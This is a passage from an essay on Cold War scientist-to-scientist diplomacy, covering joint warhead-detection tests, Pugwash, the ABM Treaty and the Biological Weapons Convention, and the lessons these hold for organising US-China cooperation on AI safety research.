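Three years after the first stations, scientists took on a dispute about sea-launched cruise missiles. American ones could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, so the Soviet Union wanted a treaty to cover them. American negotiators refused, arguing that nobody could tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection.

Cochran and Velikhov agreed in 1988 to test radiation detectors on a real ship. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov obtained the *Slava*, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, for one day, 5 July 1989. One of its launchers held a nuclear-armed cruise missile. A Soviet detector on a passing helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead's plutonium from as far as 70 metres away. On board, Soviet and American physicists measured the warhead's gamma rays, each team using its own country's instrument.

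The experiment showed that a detector could find a warhead without anyone opening the missile. It involved a single ship whose owners wanted the test to succeed, so it is weaker evidence of what a detector would catch if a navy were hiding something. It also risked exposing secrets, because gamma rays can reveal what a warhead is made of. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had flown the neutron detector over American nuclear-armed ships too, which shows that an instrument for checking treaties can also be used for spying.

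### Why a shared measurement can settle a dispute

A government accused of cheating will deny it whether or not it is guilty, so its denial is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival is testing bombs in secret. If a guilty government would deny it 99 per cent of the time and an innocent one always would, the denial leaves the analyst's estimate just below 50 per cent.

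Now suppose a seismic station would detect 90 per cent of secret testing programmes, and would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if there were none. If the station records nothing suspicious, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{no signal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

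The analyst's estimate falls from 50 to about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why both sides have to share the measurement. The calculation works only for people who believe the 90 per cent detection rate and the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Americans would have had no reason to trust a report of no detections from stations run only by the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials could have blamed any alarm from stations run only by Americans on bad equipment. Scientists who choose and calibrate the instruments together have the same reasons to believe the result.

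Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that a long technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Detailed answers about how officials test for a danger are harder to improvise than claims of good intentions. Such answers show competence, though Sheehan accepts that they don't guarantee action.

A measurement can also answer a technical question without settling the wider dispute. The American government said that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the ABM Treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. An American delegation visited in 1987 and saw that the radar had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long for directing a missile defence. This made the radar less alarming, but its location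 still broke the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later, and the Soviet government began tearing the radar down.

Governments may not use a verification method even if it is sound. American and Soviet scientists published a way to verify the destruction of warheads in 1990. The US Department of Energy did not rebut it, but questioned its value because nobody was sure how many warheads the Soviet Union had. The same joint study partly addressed this problem with a way to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has ever made. Neutrons change trace elements in the reactor's graphite, and a sample can show the total. An American national laboratory confirmed that the technique was accurate, but no arms control agreement has included it.

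### American and Russian laboratories in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories began to cooperate directly on arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, examines these laboratory programmes and others that supported Russian scientists. It finds that contacts made before the Cold War ended were among the biggest reasons for the programmes' early success. Scientists who already knew each other could propose projects while their governments were still working out what they wanted.

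That influence did not last. Russian scientists lost their resources, bureaucratic interests widened existing divisions among the experts, and many of the projects eventually faltered. The thesis attributes this to the scientists' own circumstances rather than to high politics and changing national interests, the usual explanation. It is one study of a chaotic decade, but its explanation fits Allport's condition of equal status. If one partner can no longer pay its staff, the other becomes a donor rather than a colleague. A funder of joint AI research should therefore budget for the poorer side's salaries and computing, and for more than the first year.

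*Science and Global Security*, a journal that American and Soviet scientists founded together in 1989, came out of the earlier contact and has lasted much better. It still publishes research on the technical basis of arms control.

### What exchange visitors take home

Most evidence on exchanges comes from individual careers, which can support almost any conclusion. In 1958 the Soviet Union sent Alexander Yakovlev and Oleg Kalugin to Columbia University on the same exchange. Yakovlev later became one of the main thinkers behind Gorbachev's reforms. Kalugin was already working for the KGB, the Soviet security service, and later became one of its generals. Nobody knows whether the year at Columbia changed what either man went on to do.

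Among Chinese researchers, the spread of skills is easier to trace than the spread of norms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft Research Asia, a lab the American company set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much larger neural networks and benefited researchers everywhere.

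Many Chinese researchers who go to the United States also stay for years. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The United States gains a lot from this, but researchers who stay there do not carry safety norms back to Chinese laboratories. The American students in Jones's study came home less fearful of their hosts. It would be useful to know whether Chinese visitors do too.

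The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), an American professor said that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking, two of China's leading universities, had become very hard to find. Scientists blamed visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage.

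A funder can still learn something from a small exchange by asking the home laboratory, a year after the visitor returns, which of its test procedures have changed and why. If the laboratory can name a specific procedure, that is better evidence than the visitor's good memories of the exchange.

### How much American and Chinese researchers work together

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The total alone doesn't show close ties, because both countries produce so many papers that they would share a lot of them even if researchers chose foreign partners at random.

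*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses nearly two million AI papers to estimate how many each pair of countries would write together by chance, given how much each collaborates overall. In 2021, for example, France wrote fewer papers with Tunisia (52) than with Italy (198), but it accounted for almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's collaborations and only 5 per cent of Italy's. By this standard, the United States and China drifted apart from 2000 to 2021, when the data on joint papers end. They wrote more papers together, but the total fell further below the number expected by chance.

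More recent evidence supports this. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, had seen very few collaborations and said people worried even about giving talks at Chinese universities.

The percentage of a country's papers that are joint can fall without scientists withdrawing from collaboration, if the country's total output grows faster than its joint work. Suppose joint papers rise from 100 to 150 while American output grows from 1,000 papers to 1,200 and Chinese output from 1,000 to 2,000. The joint share rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent for the United States and falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent for China. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in papers up to 2021, with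 the American rate of collaboration rising and the Chinese rate slipping slightly after 2017. *The Securitization of Science* (2026), which covers science more broadly, finds that China's share of internationally co-authored papers fell in all 20 subject areas examined between 2018 and 2022, and that growth in research at home was a major reason.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 per cent of AI research. Thirty per cent had American authors and 12 per cent had Chinese authors, although the count leaves out papers published only in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and stayed ahead, but most American safety papers had no foreign authors. Their figures exclude 2023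 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

The ranking also depends on what counts as safety. In research on bias in AI, which some definitions of safety include, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers and 29 by American and British researchers. A joint paper is also weak evidence that contact has built shared norms. Many are probably by former students and their supervisors, who learned the same habits in the same laboratory long before they wrote together. Conveners can use co-authorship figures to find people who could run a joint project, but should not report them as evidence that a project has worked.

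### Safety research that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of safety research where rivals could work together at acceptable risk. They considered four dangers: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. They then assessed these dangers in four areas where people had proposed or begun cooperation.

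| Area | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a laboratory used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an "AI incident" | A government steers the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses the machines or tampers with them |
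| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Partners learn how to get more out of a model, or learn about each other's weak points |

They judged verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas. Verification research mostly confirms claims about a system rather than improving it, and protocols are written records of what everyone already knows. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. They don't rule out the other two areas. For example, partners could jointly test models for false or biased answers without involving military secrets. The analysis covers risks but not benefits, so an area that looks safe may not be the most useful.

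A wider group produced a similar list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on a two-day meeting in May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The paper lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating. It adds risk thresholds, which are agreed points at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further precautions.

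This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the two groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write both documents, and Ben Bucknall contributed to the consensus, whose list cites his work. The participants had also accepted an invitation to a safety meeting. Their agreement shows that some people in rival companies and countries can endorse the same list, but not that a security ministry would.

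*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares joint safety research to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. The comparison is fair for companies but less reassuring for states, because Boeing and Airbus compete for customers, and neither has to worry that the other will use a safety improvement in a war.

### The fear of transferring capability

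The main objection to joint safety research is that it could also help a rival build more capable models. Some safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also make the model more useful. Evaluations raise the same problem, because researchers must get a model's best performance out of it to find out how much harm it could do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became a standard instruction in some systems. An American official could reasonably object to American scientists sharing such techniques with a rival.

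Sheehan replies that what matters is how much a technique improves safety compared with capability. If it makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it, because an accident with a Chinese model could do harm across borders. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

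The reply works well for a lock but less well for a technique whose effects are hard to measure. Nobody can yet say with confidence that a method makes a model 25 per cent safer. Bucknall and colleagues also raise the possibility that safer models will spread further, since safety advances can make a system more suitable for use. If a technique cuts the harm from each use by a quarter, total harm stays the same when use grows by about a third (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1) and rises if use grows by more. The objection is therefore strong against sharing general training methods but weak against agreeing on a common definition of an incident.

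The case for an American ban on joint research rests on the assumption that knowledge flows mainly from the United States to China. Sheehan expects some future advances in safety to come from Chinese researchers. In China-US research teams across the sciences, the share of leaders based at Chinese institutions rose from 30 per cent in 2010–2012 to 45 per cent by 2023, according to Physics World. A ban would protect American knowledge but also cut Americans off from some Chinese knowledge they would like to have.

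Research partners can transfer less to each other by working on models that anyone can already download, since neither side then gives away a model the other lacks. Bengio and colleagues put the best of these models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so they are capable enough for a realistic test. If even that is too sensitive, Sheehan suggests keeping to broader approaches to testing. Under his wider proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would improve safety for its own reasons while the two exchange warnings and good practice. This exposes less than joint research but produces no joint measurements.

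### When governments object

The choice also depends on what the law and the political climate allow, and even a brief mistake can make an ordinary form of contact risky for scientists' careers. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, effectively barred institutions under a broad set of American sanctions. They reversed the decision four days later and apologised for what they called a legal misunderstanding. The Wire China reports that the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers at that year's conference when assessing scientists' work, and that some Chinese researchers decided not to submit any.

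Exchanges and joint research are more exposed to such decisions than dialogues. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2026 would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. It would cover joint projects, co-authored papers, shared data, staff exchanges and the joint supervision of students, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an account of a report in *Science* by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Private money might get round such a rule, as Velikhov hoped it would for the seismic laboratory, but a university that depends on federal grants may not want to risk it.

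Where the law permits joint work, a convener can use a dialogue to find a factual question both sides want answered, then pay for a small project to answer it. The seismic stations began that way, at a workshop. For AI, the question could be whether an outsider can detect that a laboratory has used more computing power than it declared. Mixed teams could rent machines in a third country and train a downloadable model there. One team would secretly exceed its limit, and another would try to catch it. Exchange visitors could staff the project between meetings. After enough rounds, the two sides would have jointly measured a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. They should expect slow progress at first, as in Ghosh's factory, and agree in advance to publish the result even if the method fails.

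## Getting from scientists' agreement to government policy

Even when scientists from both sides accept the same result, someone has to persuade their governments to act on it. The best-known attempt, in which American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences should be limited, ended in the ABM Treaty of 1972. Good evidence shows that the Americans persuaded at least one important person in Moscow, but the evidence that the treaty depended on this is much weaker.

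### The Pugwash conferences

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test proved far more powerful than its designers expected, and the radioactive fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse 2018) traces the conferences to the alarm that followed. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed it. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries met at the first Pugwash conference (Gardels's figure of about thirty is too high). They came as individuals, and wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in touch and educate the public.

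The organisers of the Pugwash conferences chose participants partly for their political contacts. People could attend only by invitation, often after a personal recommendation (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). Senior members tried to include Western scientists from both left and right, and some with ties to the establishment who might quietly pass ideas to their governments. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

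Large conferences are poorly suited to changing people's minds. At the 1960 meeting in Moscow, someone proposed a smaller Soviet-American study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) argues that the scientists needed this group to have a real effect on policy. The conferences were still useful because they had introduced the members to each other when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons.

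### How a defence could be dangerous

The American argument against missile defence was hard to accept because a country seems obviously safer with a shield than without one. Jack Ruina, an engineer who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, explained the first difficulty with missile defence in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (1986). In the Battle of Britain, shooting down a tenth of the bombers in each raid was a success. A force of 100 bombers would have 90 left for the second raid and 81 for the third, and no single raid could destroy the country. If each of the 100 bombers carries a hydrogen bomb, a defence that stops half of them still lets 50 through, and one is enough to destroy a city.

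An attacker can also overwhelm a missile defence cheaply. Ruina recalled that a good decoy weighed only a pound or two, so a missile with 200 pounds of spare capacity could carry a hundred or more. Defences would also feed the arms race, because the attacker could respond by building more missiles. If a defence stops half of them, doubling their number restores the original threat, and both sides have spent a great deal of money without becoming safer.

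The second danger is that a missile defence could encourage a first strike in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The 100 survivors are enough for devastating retaliation, so neither side dares to attack. If each side also had a defence that could stop 100 missiles, it would be almost useless against a full attack, but it might stop the retaliation. Whoever fired first could then hope to escape punishment, so a mediocre defence could be worse than none. The effect also depends on where the defence is. Gell-Mann, a physicist who helped to make the case to the Soviet delegation, regarded a defence around a missile base as stabilising and one around a big city as destabilising. Protecting the base lets more missiles survive to strike back.

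Ruina described the technical weaknesses of the American system to President Kennedy on the day before Thanksgiving in 1961, and came away with the impression that Kennedy was not inclined to build it. So the Americans had raised the idea with their own government before they took it to their Soviet colleagues.

### Millionshchikov's change of mind

In early 1964 Ruina, Gell-Mann and Carl Kaysen, who had just left a senior post in the White House, brought a paper on the subject to a Pugwash conference in India and showed it first to the Soviet delegation. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that most of the Soviet scientists were afraid to speak. The head of the delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, could speak because he was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and in good standing with the Communist Party. Over breakfast he called the paper "completely crazy". He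 told the Americans, who tried not to laugh, that people in Moscow begged him for protection from American missiles and that a Soviet government that refused it would not get a single vote at the next election.

That summer Gell-Mann was at a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. Millionshchikov, who was not taking part, walked from table to table in the cafeteria until he found him. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann recalls that Millionshchikov reminded him of the paper, told him "it's not so crazy", and left for Moscow.

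Gell-Mann recorded this 33 years later, and *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems* misdates a 1967 summit meeting to 1965. But someone is more likely to misremember a year than a trip like that. Millionshchikov had also talked with American scientists at smaller meetings held between those in India and Dubna, which are a plausible cause of the change.

Nobody could have learned this from a questionnaire at the end of the conference in India. Millionshchikov had answered in front of his delegation, and he might have lost his position if he had agreed with the Americans. A convener should therefore not treat a hostile reply in a plenary session as final, and should fund a second, more private conversation a few months later.

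### From the Academy to the Kremlin

The argument still had to reach the few people who decided Soviet policy. Kaysen, Doty and George Kistiakowsky, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, went to Moscow to meet Soviet science leaders. In *A meeting in Moscow*, Gell-Mann says he thinks a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was also there. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has studied the Soviet side closely, found that several Soviet participants had personal or institutional ties to the leadership, including the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. Others could reach the leadership through superiors at the Academy. Lev Artsimovich, whom von Hippel credits alongside Millionshchikov, led Soviet research on nuclear fusion.

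The scientists' agreement took years to become government policy. In June 1967, three years after the conversation in Dubna, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged Kosygin to accept a limit on missile defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin refused because he thought defences saved lives and the limits should apply to weapons that killed people. At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them. The disagreement attracted the leaders' attention, and Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December.

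The war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed formal talks until November 1969. Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base, and in 1974 they cut this to one. A funder judging the contact in the summer of 1967, after three years, would have seen that it had persuaded a scientist but not the government.

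### An American community of experts

The political scientist Emanuel Adler attributed the treaty to ideas that spread from an "epistemic community". His 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation* defines such a community as a network of people with a recognised claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Researchers who all fear advanced AI but want different rules would meet only part of this definition.

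The community Adler describes was American, and it formed before the Soviet Union was involved. Economists, physicists and strategists worked out a theory of arms control in the 1950s and early 1960s. The American government chose their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler presents the community as an alliance of several factions that shared some common ground against rival schools of thought.

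On this account, Pugwash passed on an idea that came from elsewhere. Kraft and Sachse cite Adler's image of a "switchboard" through which people made and kept connections. Neff's uranium deal, by contrast, began with a suggestion at a workshop. The difference suggests that when an idea already has support among experts in one country, a convener can concentrate its money on finding the right listeners in the other.

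The idea of mutual deterrence also passed from the Americans to the Soviets, which weakens the hope that equal partners will work out norms together. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a discussion of research on Pugwash, note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Japanese members disliked the outcome because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, whereas the Americans and Russians had started to discuss how to live with them.

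Adler's account is strongest on the American side, where memoirs and reports show who argued for what. It is weaker on how the ideas gained acceptance in Moscow, which is what organizers of dialogues with China most need to understand.

### What the Moscow archives show

Evangelista tried to fill this gap in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, using records from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. In a review of the same title, Abrams (2001) attributes the scientists' influence to their personal credibility, which won them a hearing, and praises the book for comparing their role with other explanations.

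There is stronger evidence that the scientists had access to government than that they influenced it. Evangelista found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to the leaders about missile defence. He considers one document particularly valuable, a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972, four months after the treaty. The report was meant to justify further government support for the Soviet Pugwash group, so Millionshchikov, like anyone writing a grant report today, had every reason to exaggerate what the group had achieved.

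Soviet negotiators later used the American argument about stability, which suggests that someone had taught it to them. They may have believed it, but they may also have picked it up from American officials or repeated it to please the other side. Politicians' praise for Pugwash is even weaker evidence. Kraft and colleagues mention acknowledgements from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, but a retired statesman can easily thank a group of scientists who had little influence on his decisions.

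Kubbig nevertheless credits the American scientists with a radical change in the Soviet leadership's position, but the evidence supports a more modest claim. There is strong evidence that contact changed Millionshchikov's mind, and fairly good evidence that he and others could reach the leaders. The evidence that the leaders signed because of the argument they heard is circumstantial.

### Whether the treaty would have happened anyway

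Soviet leaders might have given up on missile defence because it was expensive and did not work. In that case they lost nothing by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and nobody needed to convince them that defences were dangerous. The American experience makes this plausible. In September 1975 the United States declared its only missile defence site, in North Dakota, fully operational, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it, even though the treaty allowed the Americans to keep it.

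Saving money does not fully explain why Moscow signed a treaty, because it could have stopped building missile defences without asking the United States to stop too. It needed an American signature only if it wanted to prevent American defences or wanted an agreement for its own sake, and both motives are likely. The United States had announced a limited defence of its own in September 1967, which gave Soviet leaders an American system to negotiate limits on. A Soviet general who only wanted his missiles to get through would have welcomed such limits, without any theory of stability.

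Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for stability does not fully explain the origins and course of the arms control talks, because both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they feared could lead to war between them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage together. If so, no single argument explains the treaty's support. The scientists' case may have persuaded some members of the coalition, while others joined for different reasons.

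If Soviet leaders still had hopes for missile defence around 1970, they were giving up something they valued, and the scientists' warning is a good explanation of why. If they had already lost hope, the warning was mostly unnecessary. The evidence does not strongly favour either view.

A funder can still put a rough figure on the contribution. Suppose the treaty had a 60 per cent chance without the scientists and an 80 per cent chance with them, and that their involvement never made it less likely. Given that the treaty happened, the chance that it would not have happened without them is

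$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.8} = 0.25$$

Both percentages are guesses, and someone who trusts Evangelista more would choose a lower first figure. The calculation is useful because it separates the claim that the scientists made a real difference to the odds of a treaty from the claim that the treaty depended on them, which admirers of Pugwash often confuse. The first can be true even though the treaty would probably have happened without them.

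### The trouble with a famous success

People study Pugwash and the ABM Treaty because the outcome was good. A case chosen for that reason can show how informal talks between scientists influence a government, but not how often they do, and few historians study the talks that had no effect. Evidence is thin across the field. According to the Wilson Center, the evidence that foundations spread their ideas about nuclear policy effectively is often fragmentary.

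The cost of each treaty depends heavily on how many dialogues achieve nothing. Karnofsky (2019) reports in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the American branch of Pugwash estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 money. Most years it made do with roughly half. At the full amount, the eight years from 1964 to 1972 would have cost about $3.3 million in 2019 money. Dividing by the invented figure of 0.25 gives about $13 million for each treaty that would not otherwise exist, which is very cheap. If only one series of dialogues in twenty does as well as Pugwash and the others achieve nothing, the cost rises to about $260 million. That may still be worth paying to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but nobody knows whether one in twenty is too high or too low.

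Karnofsky also doubts that such bargains still exist, because philanthropists now give far more money and a series of meetings between top scientists could probably raise $500,000 a year easily. Pugwash opened a channel in 1957 where there was almost none, but American and Chinese AI researchers have already written tens of thousands of papers together. One more meeting therefore adds less, unless it brings in people who have no such contacts or covers questions they avoid in their papers.

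### Closed states and open ones

Soviet scientists needed permission even to attend Pugwash meetings. In February 1960, the agenda of the Secretariat, which ran the Communist Party's daily business, included Soviet participation in a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. A scientist who wanted to change policy had to persuade the same small group of people, but if they agreed, no parliament, court or opposition party could block the change.

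In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista argues that scientists and other supporters of disarmament had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. As the political system opened up after 1989, such people could promote their ideas more freely but found it harder to get governments to carry them out. Outsiders struggle to reach decision-makers in a centralised state, but the state tends to carry out what its leaders adopt. In an open state, they can quickly find a sympathetic official or legislator, but others can block the policy.

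A centralised state can carry out a decision to cheat as efficiently as a decision to cooperate. The Soviet Union signed both the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built the Krasnoyarsk radar in violation of the first and secretly broke the second. Evangelista's finding is about whether a policy gets through the system, so it can't show that leaders intend to honour what they sign.

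The United States, the more open of the two states, ended the ABM Treaty when its withdrawal took effect in June 2002. During the 1990s a small, well-placed group of senators, including Trent Lott and Jesse Helms, pressed for missile defences and for leaving the treaty. Pugwash (2002), written as the United States was withdrawing, attributes the withdrawal partly to their skill in using Republican control of Congress. President Clinton tried to negotiate an amendment allowing a limited defence against a small attack or an accidental launch. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* says the failure of those talks helped lead to President George W. Bush's decision to leave.

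The treaty lasted thirty years, through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Reagan's plans for defences in space and the collapse of one of its two parties, so it does well on the test of surviving a political break. A change of opinion in Washington ended it. By then, few of the scientists who had made the case in the 1960s were still advising presidents, and many American politicians had come to fear a missile from North Korea more than an arms race with Russia. *Adler* (2008), a set of reading notes on Adler's article, quotes a passage that credits the American experts with suggesting conditions for withdrawal.

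A convener of AI talks should therefore expect difficulty in Washington as well as Beijing. A Chinese commitment may take longer to obtain, but an American one may need new advocates in Congress every few years. If the convener's grant ended when both governments signed, nobody would be left to recruit those advocates.

### Evidence on China

The closest evidence on how Chinese policymakers respond to foreign ideas comes from *Social States* (2008), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. He studied Chinese diplomats and arms control officials in international institutions between 1980 and 2000, and distinguished three ways taking part might change a state's behavior. Newcomers may copy other countries' procedures to get by. Officials may also go along with a rule to win approval or avoid criticism, or they may be persuaded that the rule is right.

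Johnston found signs of all three. China trained more arms control specialists as it joined the negotiations in Geneva. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 even though a ban would limit improvements to its small arsenal. Johnston attributes this largely to China's concern for its image. The best evidence of persuasion came from a regional security forum in Asia, where Chinese diplomats became more comfortable discussing security multilaterally.

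The difference between these matters to a convener because a government that follows a rule to win approval may stop once it no longer values that approval. Johnston's subjects were also officials in official bodies, mostly more than 25 years ago. The research therefore shows that Chinese policy can respond to contact with foreigners, but provides little evidence on whether scientists at an unofficial meeting could start that process.

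China's history in Pugwash is less encouraging. Evangelista and colleagues discuss a study in which the historian Gordon Barrett found that the Chinese government controlled its delegation to pursue state interests, despite the rule that scientists took part as individuals. One of the reviewers, Lodovica Clavarino, observes that scientists can influence their government, but the government can also influence the network of scientists. In a dialogue on AI safety, a foreign participant might go home and repeat a position that a Chinese ministry wrote.

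In 1996, Kubbig saw striking parallels between relations with China and those with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and recommended the Chinese Foreign Ministry as the best point of contact. That advice is now thirty years old, and ministries that regulate technology and industry also shape Chinese AI policy. A convener should find out which ministry is drafting the rule in question.

### Choosing the participants

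The ABM case suggests starting with a decision that a government has not yet made and then looking for people who can affect it, whereas conveners often start with a list of famous names. In 1964 neither superpower had committed itself to a nationwide missile defence, and by the end of the decade both wanted some kind of agreement. Kubbig counts timing among the main conditions of success. A present-day equivalent is the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. The two governments will have to decide which events to report, and scientists could help define them. A dialogue on whether either country should build advanced AI at all would address a question that both governments appear to have settled.

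Scientists' access to government is easy to overstate. A professor may sit on an advisory board that never meets, while a less senior colleague talks to the responsible official every week. The convener should ask each candidate whom they briefed in the past year, on what subject, and what happened afterwards. Indirect access also counts, as it did for the Soviet scientists who worked through the Academy. A candidate who cannot name anyone may still be worth inviting for their expertise, but somebody else will have to brief officials.

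Scientists with good access to government are often the least free to speak. Millionshchikov could talk because the party trusted him, and it trusted him partly because he defended its position. American scientists also faced restrictions. Evangelista and colleagues mention that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official American advisory board to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Demanding complete independence would be unrealistic. A better test is whether a scientist has ever told their own government something it did not want to hear and kept their post afterwards. Colleagues at home can often answer this more reliably than the candidate.

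Scientists who are popular abroad may lack standing at home. A Chinese researcher whom American conveners admire for speaking frankly may for that reason have little influence in Beijing, and few members of Congress may listen to an American who has spent years praising cooperation with China. Conveners can gauge a candidate's standing by checking whether domestic colleagues who take no interest in the dialogue respect the candidate's work.

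The source of the money can damage that standing. Cyrus Eaton, the steel magnate who paid for the first Pugwash conference, was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Karnofsky recounts that anticommunists used this to attack Pugwash, and that the scientists eventually gave up Eaton's support, although they struggled to replace it. American and Chinese participants today could face similar questions about money from the other's country. To avoid this, each side could pay for its own people, or the convener could find a funder in a third country.

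Few candidates will have access, independence and standing, so it makes sense to choose delegates who make up for each other's weaknesses. One might be a senior figure whom ministers know but who will be cautious in public. Another might be a younger engineer who can say plainly what a laboratory's tests would miss. They should have worked together before, because the senior delegate will have to trust the engineer's judgement when an official asks whether the foreigners' argument is sound. If the convener can bring only one of them back for a second meeting, it should probably be the one with access, even if that person called the idea crazy at the first.

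## Testing agreement against conduct

A scientist with good access to officials can relay an argument to their government, but foreign colleagues may never learn whether the government then keeps its word. For about twenty years, Soviet scientists attended international conferences and Soviet diplomats defended a ban on biological weapons, while other Soviet scientists, and sometimes the same ones, secretly developed such weapons.

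### A ban without inspectors

In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows defensive work, such as research on vaccines, and it has no inspectors. A British draft had included some provision for investigating violations, but the two superpowers dropped it.

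That September Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Soviet Pugwash leader, defended the group's funding in a report that listed the convention among the agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. Evangelista (2023) reproduces the list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov may well have believed that his government would comply with the convention.

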